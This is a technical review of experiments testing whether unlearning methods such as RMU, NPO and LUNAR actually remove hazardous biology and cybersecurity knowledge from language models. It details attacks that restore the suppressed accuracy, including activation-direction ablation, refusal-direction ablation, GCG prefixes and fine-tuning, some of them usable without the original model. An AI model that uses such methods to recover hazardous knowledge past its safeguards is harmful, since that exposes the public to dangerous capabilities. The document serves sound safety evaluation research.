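The method probably also underestimates what ablation could recover. It recovered 57% for RMU, whereas ablating a separate direction at each layer recovered everything in an RMU version of Zephyr-7B. The 36% not recovered in the NPO model may therefore be due to an imperfect estimate of the direction rather than to knowledge missing from the model.

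The GradDiff and NPO-ILU failures need different explanations. The GradDiff model scored no better than guessing on MMLU, so it had lost nearly everything the benchmark tests, and removing one direction could hardly repair that. NPO-ILU had almost the same MMLU score as NPO, yet ablating it produced no confirmed recovery. The ILU penalty doesn't prevent recovery in general, because ILU-RMU recovered about as much as RMU. It may spread NPO's changes over more directions, but the experiment doesn't test this.

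The post also rules out refusal of hazardous questions, the most obvious explanation for ILU-RMU's low biology score. Ablating the model's refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0% but didn't raise its biology score (the 95% confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 points). Ablating the difference between the unlearned and original models on biology texts recovered 61%, so the two directions have separate effects in this model.

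### How much general damage can explain

Ablation may fail to restore all the accuracy because the ablated model is worse at everything. Its MMLU score allows a rough estimate of this effect. After ablation, the NPO model scored 45.6% on MMLU, which is 20.6 points above guessing, while the original was 33.1 points above guessing. The ablated model thus kept 62% of the original's advantage. If damage reduced the biology score in the same proportion, a model with no suppressed biology would score

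$$25 + 0.62 \times (64.4 - 25) \approx 49.5.$$

The same calculation for all three models on biology gives:

| | Expected from general damage alone | Measured after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 63.4 | 64.7 |
| NPO | 49.5 | 45.1 |
| DPO | 50.8 | 50.7 |

On this estimate, general damage from the ablation could account for all of the accuracy still missing in the DPO model and most of it in the NPO model. The estimate assumes that the ablation damages biology and general knowledge equally, which may be wrong. Ablating the same directions from the original model would be a better test. If its biology score also fell to about 50%, the missing points would be a side effect of the ablation.

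Some of the damage came from unlearning itself. The NPO model that had unlearned only biology also lost 5.7 points on cybersecurity, and the corresponding DPO model lost 9.1.

General damage doesn't explain the cybersecurity result for NPO, though. After ablation at layer 15 alone, the model's MMLU score was only 2.7 points below the original model's. The calculation predicts about 41% on cybersecurity, but the model scored 35.0%. Either the knowledge was no longer there or other changes still suppressed it.

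### Suppression along many directions

Łucki and colleagues ablated only one direction per layer. If NPO pushes the activations in a different direction for each answer, ablating one direction can't undo all of the suppression. The difference in means also finds such changes poorly, because it keeps only what they have in common. In the example with four letters, the pushes average to zero, so the estimated direction would contain none of them.

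The difference between ablating one layer and ablating all of them supports this explanation. In the biology NPO model, ablating the best single layer recovered about 24% of the loss and ablating all layers recovered 45%, as expected if many layers contribute. Work on refusal also found that ablating several directions suppressed refusal more than ablating one. One could test this directly by ablating more and more directions per layer, estimated from differences on individual questions, and checking whether biology accuracy rises further without a loss on MMLU.

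The IDK-AP result fits less well with the view that a common answer leads to a common offset. IDK-AP training favours much the same reply to every forget-set question, but ablation recovered only 7.2 points, or 19% of the loss. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, and this model didn't have the incoherent output that made the NPO result hard to interpret. Its suppression may depend on many directions, or the training may have removed some of the knowledge. General damage to the model is also possible, given its MMLU score of 47.3%.

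### Whether some of the knowledge is gone

Łucki and colleagues say that NPO "shows signs of deep unlearning" because it withstood their attacks better than RMU or DPO did. But ablation also failed to restore the DPO model's full score, which weakens the case that NPO removed the knowledge. Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence that NPO left most of the knowledge in the weights, since all their models regained the lost biology accuracy after training on 1,000 examples from the retain set.

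Attacks with text lead to a similar conclusion. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, tested five unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They report no ablation of directions, but they did use the modified GCG attack from Łucki and colleagues, which searches for text to place before the question. These are their biology results in per cent for RMU, NPO and OrthoGrad:

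| Model and method | Original | Unlearned | With GCG | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 69.1 | 25.0 | 28.1 | 7 |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 69.1 | 29.5 | 54.2 | 62 |
| Llama-3-8B, OrthoGrad | 69.1 | 27.4 | 62.5 | 84 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 65.9 | 31.7 | 36.4 | 14 |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 65.9 | 25.3 | 51.7 | 65 |
| Zephyr-7B, OrthoGrad | 65.9 | 30.7 | 47.4 | 47 |

OrthoGrad is an unlearning method that removes from the forget-set gradient any component along the gradients of a small retain set, so that unlearning interferes less with other knowledge. The attack changed no weights, so the accuracy it recovered in the NPO and OrthoGrad models must have come largely from knowledge the models still contained.

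Diamant and colleagues describe RMU's erasure as robust because its scores stayed low under all the attacks. The ablation results contradict this for Zephyr-7B. Using the same released RMU model, Łucki and colleagues recovered all the lost biology accuracy by ablation and most of it with their own GCG text. Suppressed knowledge can therefore look erased when an attack fails, so the unsuccessful ablations of NPO-ILU and IDK-AP don't prove that those methods erased knowledge.

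*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) proposes a test for remaining knowledge that doesn't require finding a suppression direction. The test copies activations from the unlearned model into the original model, one layer at a time, and checks whether the original can still predict the forgotten answer from them. Repeating this with a model that never learned the forget set shows which layers matter and how much the prediction should worsen if the knowledge is gone. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the comparison model.

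No such comparison model is available for hazardous biology. The test also examines activations rather than weights, like the linear probes that Li and colleagues used on RMU, so an offset that disturbs the activations could give suppressed knowledge the same score as erased knowledge.

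## Which direction matters and what is needed to find it

Ablation can fail to restore accuracy because it deletes the wrong direction. Researchers use differences in means to estimate at least three kinds of direction in language models. A refusal direction controls whether the model declines a request. A topic direction marks a text as hazardous. The offset is what unlearning adds to the activations. Each needs its own contrast:

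| Direction | Averages to compare |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Refused and accepted prompts in one model, at the last token before the answer |
| Hazardous topic | Hazardous and harmless prompts in one model, at the last token of the request |
| Unlearning offset | The unlearned and the original model on the same hazardous prompts |

The contrast determines what ablation removes. If $r$ has length one and points along $\mu_1 - \mu_2$, ablating it from both averages makes them equal:

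$$\mu_1' - \mu_2' = (\mu_1 - \mu_2) - r\,\bigl(r \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_2)\bigr) = 0.$$

Ablating the offset direction returns the unlearned model's average activation on hazardous prompts to the original model's, except for the component along $r$, which both lose. Ablating a topic direction instead makes the average activations on hazardous and harmless texts the same, so the model loses information about the text's subject.

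### Harmfulness and refusal

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a direction found by comparing the two kinds of prompt could represent either refusal or topic. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two using harmful requests that three chat models accepted and harmless requests that they refused. Activations at the last token of the request mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer, grouped by whether the model refused. Removing the template tokens after the request lowered Llama-3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%.

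The harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2 7B, yet adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. At the best layer in Llama-3 8B, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%. To distinguish them, Zhao and colleagues asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests moved the answers from "No" towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". This suggests that only the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request. But "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the test doesn't show exactly what the refusal direction represents.

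Harmfulness directions also varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. A topic direction for biology may therefore help little with cybersecurity, while one refusal direction might work for both.

### Whether refusal hides the knowledge

An unlearned model could score badly on hazardous biology because it has learned to refuse such questions. The non-peer-reviewed forum post on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B tested this by ablating refusal directions. Its author first checked on separate harmful requests that each direction controlled refusal, because ablating an ineffective direction would not test whether refusal caused the low scores.

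Only the direction for ILU-RMU passed this check. Ablating it cut refusals from 98% to 0%, but the 95% confidence interval excluded biology gains above 1.4 points, less than 4% of the accuracy the model had lost. Ablating random directions or a control direction constructed the same way had no effect on accuracy either.

The original model also refused 98% of harmful requests, yet it scored 73.2% on biology, so an ordinary refusal mechanism doesn't by itself lower a multiple-choice score. ILU-RMU might have acquired a separate refusal mechanism for biology that the general direction misses. This is less likely because refusal directions are similar across risk categories, and ablating the offset did restore much of ILU-RMU's accuracy.

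The other five models could not settle the question:

- In the RMU model, ablation reduced refusals only partly, so the remaining refusal could still have affected the score.
- The IDK-AP model, trained to answer "I don't know", had a refusal rate of 0% before ablation, which left nothing to remove.
- The GradDiff model refused less after ablation, but its output was too degraded to interpret.
- The NPO and NPO-ILU models wrote such incoherent text that the author couldn't measure refusal meaningfully.

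The IDK-AP result shows that ordinary refusal does not cause that model's low biology score. A direction that produces "I don't know" answers might, but harmful requests that the model accepts can't be used to find it. Finding it would require comparing questions the model answers with questions where it says it doesn't know.

### Estimating the offset without the original model

Estimating the offset by comparing two models requires the original model, which a developer may never have released. Łucki and colleagues tested an alternative that uses only the unlearned model, comparing its activations on hazardous questions with those on harmless text, either Wikipedia articles or MMLU questions.

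This contrast mixes the offset with the topic. Let $\delta$ be the change that unlearning made to the average activation on a group of texts. Then

$$\mu^{\text{unlearned}}_{\text{hazardous}} - \mu^{\text{unlearned}}_{\text{harmless}} = \bigl(\mu^{\text{original}}_{\text{hazardous}} - \mu^{\text{original}}_{\text{harmless}}\bigr) + \bigl(\delta_{\text{hazardous}} - \delta_{\text{harmless}}\bigr).$$

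The first bracket is the difference in topic already present in the original model. The second is the offset, minus anything unlearning also added to harmless text.

Suppose the original activations are $(1, 2, 0)$ on hazardous text and $(1, -1, 0)$ on harmless text, and unlearning adds 10 on the third axis to hazardous text only. Ablating the true offset direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, restores both original vectors. Subtracting the unlearned model's harmless activation from its hazardous one gives a different direction, $(0, 3, 10)$. Ablating this direction turns both vectors into about $(1, -0.92, 0.28)$, which removes most of the offset but also removes the difference between the two texts' activations.

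The results for biology on Zephyr-7B are below. Each cell gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, then on MMLU, in per cent:

| Comparison activations | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.9 / 56.8 | 45.7 / 45.8 | 56.1 / 48.2 |
| Unlearned model on Wikipedia | 52.5 / 52.4 | 49.4 / 45.4 | 47.8 / 45.1 |
| Unlearned model on MMLU questions | 54.6 / 53.7 | 42.2 / 42.4 | 56.1 / 46.5 |

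For RMU, ablating the substitute directions recovered 66% and 72% of the lost biology accuracy, while ablating the direction found by comparison with the original model recovered all of it. The substitutes also left MMLU three to four points lower, which is consistent with their containing information that the model uses on other subjects. Even so, someone without the original model could restore most of the lost biology accuracy.

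For NPO, comparing activations with those on Wikipedia text within the unlearned model worked slightly better than comparing them with the original model's, possibly because NPO also changes activations on harmless text. The comparison within the unlearned model subtracts that shared change, while the comparison between models includes it in the direction to ablate. However, using MMLU instead of Wikipedia worked worse than comparing with the original model, so the advantage depends on the choice of harmless text.

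The cybersecurity results partly support this explanation. Ablating the directions found by comparison with the original model had reduced the NPO model to chance on MMLU. The substitute directions did less general damage, leaving MMLU accuracy at 43.7% and 42.5%. But accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was only 25.1% and 28.1%, lower than before ablation. The DPO model also scored lower with either substitute than with no ablation, although directions found using the original model had recovered some of its accuracy. The substitutes improved cybersecurity accuracy only for the RMU model, which reached 37.3% and 39.3%, compared with 41.2% using the original model.

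Łucki and colleagues also mention fine-tuning the unlearned model until its protections disappear and using the result in place of the original model. An attacker would gain little from this, since the fine-tuned model would already answer the questions. A researcher could still use it to test whether the change that fine-tuning reverses lies along a few directions.

### Doing without the hazardous prompts

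It may also be possible to estimate the offset without examples of the forgotten material. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes directions from a model's weights instead of from activations on chosen prompts. On the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, it reports recovering 76.92% of the original performance on biology and 38.61% on cybersecurity, with little effect on MMLU. These percentages must be shares of the lost accuracy, because the unlearned model still had about 65% of the original's cybersecurity accuracy before any intervention. They are close to the 71% and 45% reported in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, which used hazardous prompts. The method worked least well on models unlearned with WHP ("Who's Harry Potter"), perhaps because supervised fine-tuning had edited their knowledge more deeply.

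*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) estimates a direction by unlearning facts other than the target facts. The target model had unlearned facts about a set of authors. The researchers made an auxiliary model unlearn different authors, taken from the retain set, and computed steering vectors from the difference between its activations and those of the model before unlearning. Steering the target model with these vectors recovered over half of the performance it had lost on its own English forget set. The vectors came only from English text but also recovered some of the forgotten material in other languages, especially Chinese. Since the vectors were estimated without the target facts, unlearning different facts must have changed the activations in partly the same way. The researchers chose the steering strength that recovered the most, so the result is a worst case for the defender.

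### The first principal component

Principal component analysis can search for the offset without labels for which model produced each activation, although Łucki and colleagues still needed both models to collect the activations. Ablating the first principal component gave the RMU model a score of 53.7% on biology with the chat template, a recovery share of 69%, but only 34.1% without the template.

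The first principal component recovers the shift caused by unlearning only if that shift causes more variation than anything else. If half the activations come from each model and unlearning shifts all of its half by a vector of length $d$, the shift contributes a variance of $d^2/4$ along its direction, or about 10.6 for a shift of 6.5. If the activations vary more than that along some other direction, for example because of the text's subject or a token's position, the first principal component may point there instead. A difference in means avoids this problem because it averages over such variation.

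The large gap between the two prompt formats is harder to explain. A DPO model that Łucki and colleagues had trained only with the chat template also showed a gap, scoring 28.7% on biology with the template and 46.8% without it. They suggest that language models can keep separate behaviours for different settings. If ablating a direction doesn't recover knowledge in one format, the ablation should also be tested in the other before anyone concludes that the knowledge is gone.

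### LUNAR and a deliberate redirection to "I don't know"

RMU's offset points in a random direction. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, instead chose an offset that makes the model say it cannot answer. They took the difference between two averages in the original model:

$$d = \mu_{\text{reference}} - \mu_{\text{forget}}.$$

The reference prompts are either harmful requests, which the model refuses, or questions about imaginary countries and creatures, to which it responds that it has no information. LUNAR trains an MLP so that its output moves by $d$ on forget texts and stays unchanged on retain texts. The basic version changes only that MLP's output matrix $W$, in one layer.

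This objective leads naturally to an edit of rank one, meaning that every column of the change is a multiple of the same vector. If $t$ is the MLP's internal vector, the edited matrix should produce $Wt + d$ on forget texts and $Wt$ on retain texts. From the formula that Shen and colleagues derive for the best weights, it follows that, without its regularisation term,

$$W' = W + d\,v^\top, \qquad W't = Wt + d\,(v \cdot t).$$

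The vector $v$ works as a detector, with $v \cdot t$ ideally close to 1 on forget texts and 0 on retain texts. The MLP's output still includes the original output $Wt$. Ablating $d$ from the MLP's output removes the added term, whatever its size, and removes only the part of $Wt$ that lies along $d$.

Shen and colleagues report that LUNAR resists attackers who know the weights. They tested a version of LUNAR that edits several layers on Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2 7B, using PISTOL, a synthetic dataset of 20 contracts with 20 questions each. They scored answers with ROUGE-1, which here is the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. Skipping the edited layers raised the score to between 0.115 and 0.150, and rounding the weights to four bits gave at most 0.167. Paraphrasing the questions had little effect.

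They also tried to reverse the redirection by subtracting the exact vector $d$ at each edited layer. ROUGE-1 was 0.000 for Llama-2 and Gemma and 0.160 for Qwen2. They suggest that training never reaches its target exactly, so subtraction doesn't restore the original activations. In the formula above, subtraction leaves $d\,(v \cdot t - 1)$, which is zero only if $v \cdot t = 1$. Ablation doesn't depend on that condition, so the failure of subtraction is only weak evidence that the knowledge is inaccessible.

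A 2026 forum post that was not peer reviewed describes an attack on the single-layer version on Llama-2 7B, also with PISTOL. Comparing the original and edited weights showed that the change was close to rank one. Ablating the main direction of that change raised the model's first-attempt accuracy on forget-set questions from about 5% to 100%, so the original answers were still available at the edited layer.

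The author then estimated the direction without the original weights, by comparing forget-set questions that the model refused with other questions that it answered. The averages for the two groups differed by far the most at layer 22, the layer LUNAR had edited. The estimated direction had a cosine similarity of 0.988 with the one from the weights, but ablating it restored only 45% of first attempts.

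A cosine of 0.988 leaves more error than it may seem to. Ablating the estimated direction completely would still leave a remainder of

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.988^2} \approx 0.15$$

times the offset's length. If the offset is much longer than the ordinary activation, that remainder could still change an answer. The author also got the best result at half strength, which would leave more of the offset in place. Higher strengths produced garbled text, and lower ones gave plausible but wrong answers. An attacker without the correct answers could notice the garbled text but might not recognise the wrong answers.

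In a separate attack, the author used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. First-attempt accuracy rose from 5% to 60%, mainly through changes to layers before the edited one. This is weaker evidence of stored knowledge, because the reward depended on the correct answers. But before this training, the unlearned model had produced a correct answer within 16 attempts for about 30% of the questions.

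The post doesn't directly contradict the robustness results, since Shen and colleagues tested edits in several layers and subtracted vectors instead of ablating them. Its author acknowledges that spreading the redirection over more layers might make both attacks harder. The dataset also limits the result, because PISTOL's contracts contain invented names and random details that the model learns through fine-tuning shortly before unlearning them. Knowledge of a real subject comes from many pre-training documents and probably involves more of the network, so it may be harder to recover. Shen and colleagues also used LUNAR to unlearn common facts from pre-training, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, but the post's author did not test the attacks on such a model.

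## What restored accuracy proves about stored knowledge

When ablation raises an unlearned model's accuracy, researchers conclude that the knowledge was in the weights all along. The argument has three premises:

1. The ablation does not supply the answers.
2. Accuracy rises by more than chance can explain.
3. A model cannot reach the higher accuracy without the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the conclusion a precise meaning. Take a question whose answer is practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and call the answer $Y$. Had the answer been different, the training data and the original weights $\theta$ would have differed too. An unlearning procedure $U$ removes the answer completely if and only if

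$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information, the number of bits of information that the unlearned weights contain about the answer. If it is zero, no analysis of the weights can do better than guessing. If an ablated model does far better than guessing, and the ablation added no information about the answers, then the mutual information was above zero.

### Whether the directions could contain the answers

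It is tempting to say that a few vectors are too small to hold an answer key, but they are not. A complete key to the 1,273 biology questions takes

$$1{,}273 \times \log_2 4 = 2{,}546 \text{ bits}.$$

Łucki and colleagues ablated one direction at each of 32 layers. Each direction has 4,096 numbers, for a total of 131,072. At one bit per number, they could store the answer key about 50 times. A key that was right on only 65% of the questions would need less space, about 640 bits.

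The premise therefore depends on how the directions are computed. Each one is an average over thousands of questions from outside the benchmark, and the procedure does not adjust it to raise the benchmark score. If a researcher picks the best of 16 candidate directions by their scores, that choice can convey at most $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits about the answer key.

Restored accuracy is weaker evidence of stored knowledge when the intervention was optimised, because the intervention may itself supply the answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to the modified GCG attack in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. The attack places 100 tokens before a question, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 these can carry about 1,500 bits. The researchers estimate that answering 55% of the biology questions takes about 1,430 bits. To demonstrate the risk, they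 trained a small Llama model on the benchmark until it had memorised the questions, then used seven of the questions to optimise a text on that model. Placing the text before the questions raised the accuracy of the ordinary Llama model, which had not had this training, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the text injected knowledge. But the answers to seven questions amount to only 14 bits, so any other answers must have leaked through the memorising model. The text may also have helped a weak model use its stored knowledge better, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

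Ablation may also leak answers, because the usual difference in means uses activations from the original model, which contains them. Averaging should remove the answers, but estimating the directions from the unlearned model alone avoids the risk. No processing of the unlearned weights can create information about $Y$ that they lack, and directions estimated from the RMU model alone still recovered about two thirds of its lost biology accuracy.

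A direct control would be to apply RMU and then ablation to a model that never had the knowledge. Its score should return only to its low starting level. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes several suitable models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on data filtered to remove texts on dangerous biology, and suggests using them to study unlearning.

### How much of a gain could be chance

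Running the same multiple-choice test twice on the same model gives essentially the same score. Chance comes in because the questions are only a sample of what one could ask about the subject. For accuracy $A$ on $n$ independent questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}.$$

With $A = 0.647$ and $n = 1{,}273$, the standard error is 1.3 points, so the 95% margin is about 2.6 points either way. For a difference between two scores, the margin is about 3.7 points if the errors are independent. It is usually smaller in practice because both models answer the same questions.

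Ablation raised the RMU model's score by 34.8 points and the NPO model's by 15.6, both far outside this margin. But for the NPO model that had unlearned cybersecurity, ablation at one layer raised the score by only 2.3 points. The margin on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions is about 2.9 points, so that gain could be due to chance.

Sampling error also makes it uncertain whether the recovery was complete. The ablated RMU model scored 0.3 points above the original on biology, but the margin of error is 3.7 points, so its true accuracy could be about 3.4 points below the original's. Up to a tenth of the accuracy lost to unlearning might still be missing.

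These margins are right only if every question tests something different. Deeb and Roger started with the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, removed duplicates and questions that relied on similar facts, and kept 785. Their filter was deliberately aggressive, and they say that most of the questions it removed weren't real overlaps. If only 785 questions were independent, the margins would roughly double. The result for RMU would still be clear, but the 7.2 points that ablation recovered for IDK-AP, the method that teaches a model to answer "I don't know", would be borderline.

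### Guessing, shortcuts and answer formats

A model can choose the correct letter without knowing the answer. If it knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, then

$$A = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad k = \frac{A - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

A score of 64.7% therefore corresponds to knowing about 53% of the answers. This correction doesn't change recovery shares, because it rescales the original, unlearned and ablated scores the same way.

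Shortcuts are harder to correct for. A model might do better than guessing by choosing the longest option, or by using general biology to rule out the least plausible ones. To address this, O'Brien and colleagues prepared a subset of the WMDP biology questions that is more robust to shortcuts, and a cloze subset, in which the model completes a statement instead of choosing a letter.

Shortcuts matter for ablation because an RMU model loses them too. Once a hazardous keyword triggers the offset, the model can hardly use the rest of the question. Removing the offset restores general biology and test-taking skill along with any hazardous knowledge, so a fair baseline would be the score of a model that lacks only the hazardous knowledge. If that score were, for example, 40%, an ablated model's score of 42% would be almost no evidence of hazardous knowledge, and 45% would not be much more. Full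 recovery is much harder to explain by shortcuts. The original model had the same shortcuts and scored 64.4%, so an ablated model that matched it would, in this example, also have regained the 24 points that shortcuts could not provide.

Answer formats cause a different problem when an evaluation lets the model write its answer and then looks for a letter. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) counts an answer without a letter as wrong, which can push the score below the level of guessing. On biology, the RMU version of Zephyr-7B was right on 14.6% of all questions but on 39.1% of those it answered with a letter. With five solved questions about professional law placed before each biology question, the model's overall score nearly doubled, to 27.4%, because it gave a letter more often. Its accuracy on the questions it answered with a letter fell to 35.0%.

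*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compared scoring a model's written answers with scoring the logits of the four answer letters. Only 40% of the RMU model's answers began with a letter, and about 40% of those were right. With ELM, another unlearning method, 90% of answers were in the right format, but accuracy was only about 30%. The two kinds of score were strongly correlated across models, so the paper concludes that answers without a letter were not masking retained knowledge.

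Łucki and colleagues score models by their logits, so becoming more willing to answer doesn't by itself raise a model's score, and the format can't explain their ablation results.

### What ablated models write

Choosing the right option is easier than explaining it. The author of the forum post on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B, which was not peer reviewed, had the RMU and ILU-RMU models write out their reasoning after ablation and graded the texts. One group contained questions that a model answered correctly only after the intervention, and the other contained questions that it had answered correctly throughout. The figures are percentages of texts:

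| | Reasoning supports the answer | Text doesn't support the answer | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct | 40 | 23 | 37 |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63 | 0 | 37 |
| ILU-RMU, newly correct | 47 | 10 | 43 |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Reasoning supported fewer than half of the newly correct answers. The rest of the gain may still be real, because even answers that were correct both before and after ablation had supporting reasoning only 60 to 63% of the time. In the original model, about 6.7% of texts were contradictory, so the unlearned models wrote much worse explanations in general, including on questions where ablation hadn't changed the outcome.

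Lucky guesses probably explain some of the rest. By the formula above, the RMU model, which scored 53.9% after ablation, would have gotten about 29% of its correct answers by guessing. That is enough to account for the 23% of newly correct answers whose text didn't support them. The samples were also small. All the percentages are consistent with groups of 30 texts, and at that size a difference of about 25 points between two rows could be due to chance.

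Łucki and colleagues found a similar gap between choosing answers and writing them when they altered the spelling of questions to keep RMU's offset from appearing. They measured the RMU model's perplexity on the original model's answers. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. On unaltered questions, the RMU model's perplexity was about 1,600 times the original model's. With the spelling changes that brought multiple-choice accuracy closest to normal, it was still about 20 times the original's. The odd spelling may have caused part of that difference, but the model's text was clearly still far from normal even when its test score was nearly normal. Feng and colleagues also report that the modified GCG attack nearly restored accuracy when they scored by letter probability, but helped little when the model had to write the answer.

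A restored score is good evidence that the weights contain enough information to pick out the right answer, but much weaker evidence that the ablated model could explain the subject.

### When ablation fails but fine-tuning works

A failed ablation doesn't show that the knowledge was gone, even though a successful one shows that it was there, because the ablation may have missed some of the directions or damaged the model. Training the model on data that doesn't contain the answers gives an independent check. If the answers come back, they must have been in the weights, and the ablation failed to recover them.

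Łucki and colleagues ran this check with only ten examples from the retain set, which covers harmless biology. They went through the ten examples three times. These are the biology results for Zephyr-7B in per cent:

| | Unlearned | After ablation | After training on ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 64.7 | 61.6 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 45.1 | 52.7 |
| DPO | 27.9 | 50.7 | 57.0 |

For NPO and DPO, ten harmless examples recovered six to eight more points of accuracy than ablation did, while MMLU fell by less than two points. The weights therefore still held at least that much of the knowledge that ablation had failed to restore.

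Feng and colleagues raise a serious objection to this kind of test. Fine-tuning may teach a model to do well on a benchmark even if the training and test questions share no facts. They wrote multiple-choice questions about the fictitious authors in TOFU and trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions. Its accuracy on questions about other authors rose significantly, although it could not have known anything about those authors. The questions evidently contained patterns that helped the model choose the right option.

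Training on a very different kind of data makes this less likely. The author of the forum post fine-tuned the same six models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The original model scored 73.2% on biology. All figures are percentages:

| Method | Biology, best ablation | Biology, after GSM8K | MMLU before GSM8K | MMLU after GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 53.9 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
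| ILU-RMU | 57.9 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| NPO | 56.4 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| IDK-AP | 42.1 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 |
| GradDiff | none confirmed | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |
| NPO-ILU | none confirmed | 44.3 | 54.7 | 57.1 |

Training on mathematics problems brought the RMU model's biology score to less than four points below the original model's, whereas ablation had left it almost 16 points below. Mathematics problems can't have taught the model virology, so it must still have had most of the knowledge that ablation failed to recover.

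The GradDiff result is harder to interpret. Its biology score more than doubled, but so did its MMLU score, which had been at the level of guessing. The training seems to have restored the model's general abilities, so much of the gain on biology may come from general knowledge and test-taking skill.

NPO-ILU gained 17 points on biology and only 2.4 on MMLU. The author doesn't count this as genuine recovery because the model still writes incoherent text. That is a fair judgement of the model's usefulness, but incoherence doesn't explain why so many more of its answers are now correct. The weights probably contain some information about those answers, even though no ablation had revealed it.

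Neither ablation nor the mathematics training always recovers more. Ablation recovered seven points more on NPO, but both recovered little on IDK-AP. IDK-AP is therefore the best candidate among the six for real loss of knowledge, unless general damage explains the result.

Doshi and Stickland got even fuller recovery by training on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. Rephrasing and translating the questions had completely failed to get around unlearning in one model, an RMU version of Llama-3-8B. After training on the web pages, that model scored 72.0% on the biology questions, slightly above the original model's 71.0%. In most cases 100 training steps were enough. General web text may contain some relevant biology, but 100 steps would be very little training for a model to learn the subject from it.

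### Relearning some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger designed a test that allows much more training without revealing the answers. They split the facts to be unlearned into two sets, $T$ and $V$, chosen so that knowing the facts in $T$ doesn't help anyone guess those in $V$. After unlearning both sets, they retrain the model on $T$ and measure its accuracy on $V$. Retraining on $T$ should undo any general block on using the unlearned facts, so if the model answers questions about $V$ correctly again, those facts were never removed.

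Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in $T$ and 157 in $V$. They tested RMU, GradDiff and a method that trains the model on incorrect answers. The facts came from MMLU, the dates of twentieth-century events, and the WMDP questions that passed their filter. In every case, the unlearned model reached at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still recovered the forgotten dates. The RMU developers' unlearned version of Zephyr-7B also regained most of its lost accuracy.

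Deeb and Roger's 88% is one accuracy divided by another, without subtracting what a model could get by guessing, so it is not the share of lost accuracy that was recovered. If the original model scored 65%, a model that only guessed would have a ratio of 38%. A ratio of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which is about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing. They also report the best result from several epochs and learning rates, which favours high scores, but they do the same for the original model. The margin of error is about 5.5 points.

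The test gave a different result for facts the model had learned shortly before unlearning. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, taught them to the model by fine-tuning and then unlearned them. RMU still left most of the information in place. After GradDiff or training on incorrect answers, however, retraining raised accuracy on the held-out birthdays to less than 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods seem to have removed nearly everything. Unlearning may therefore look more thorough on invented facts than it would on knowledge from pre-training.

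Deeb and Roger also checked that the test could detect knowledge they knew was there. They taught the model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining. But they warn that a low score on $V$ doesn't guarantee removal, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others.

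Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, ran a similar test in which the model had to write the answer, so guessing among four options couldn't help. They made a Llama-2 model unlearn the Harry Potter books, then retrained it on excerpts that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" and the retrained one answered "Hermione Granger". Retraining recovered the missing keywords in more than 70% of cases when unlearning had been light. It was less effective after longer unlearning, and more retraining didn't always help.

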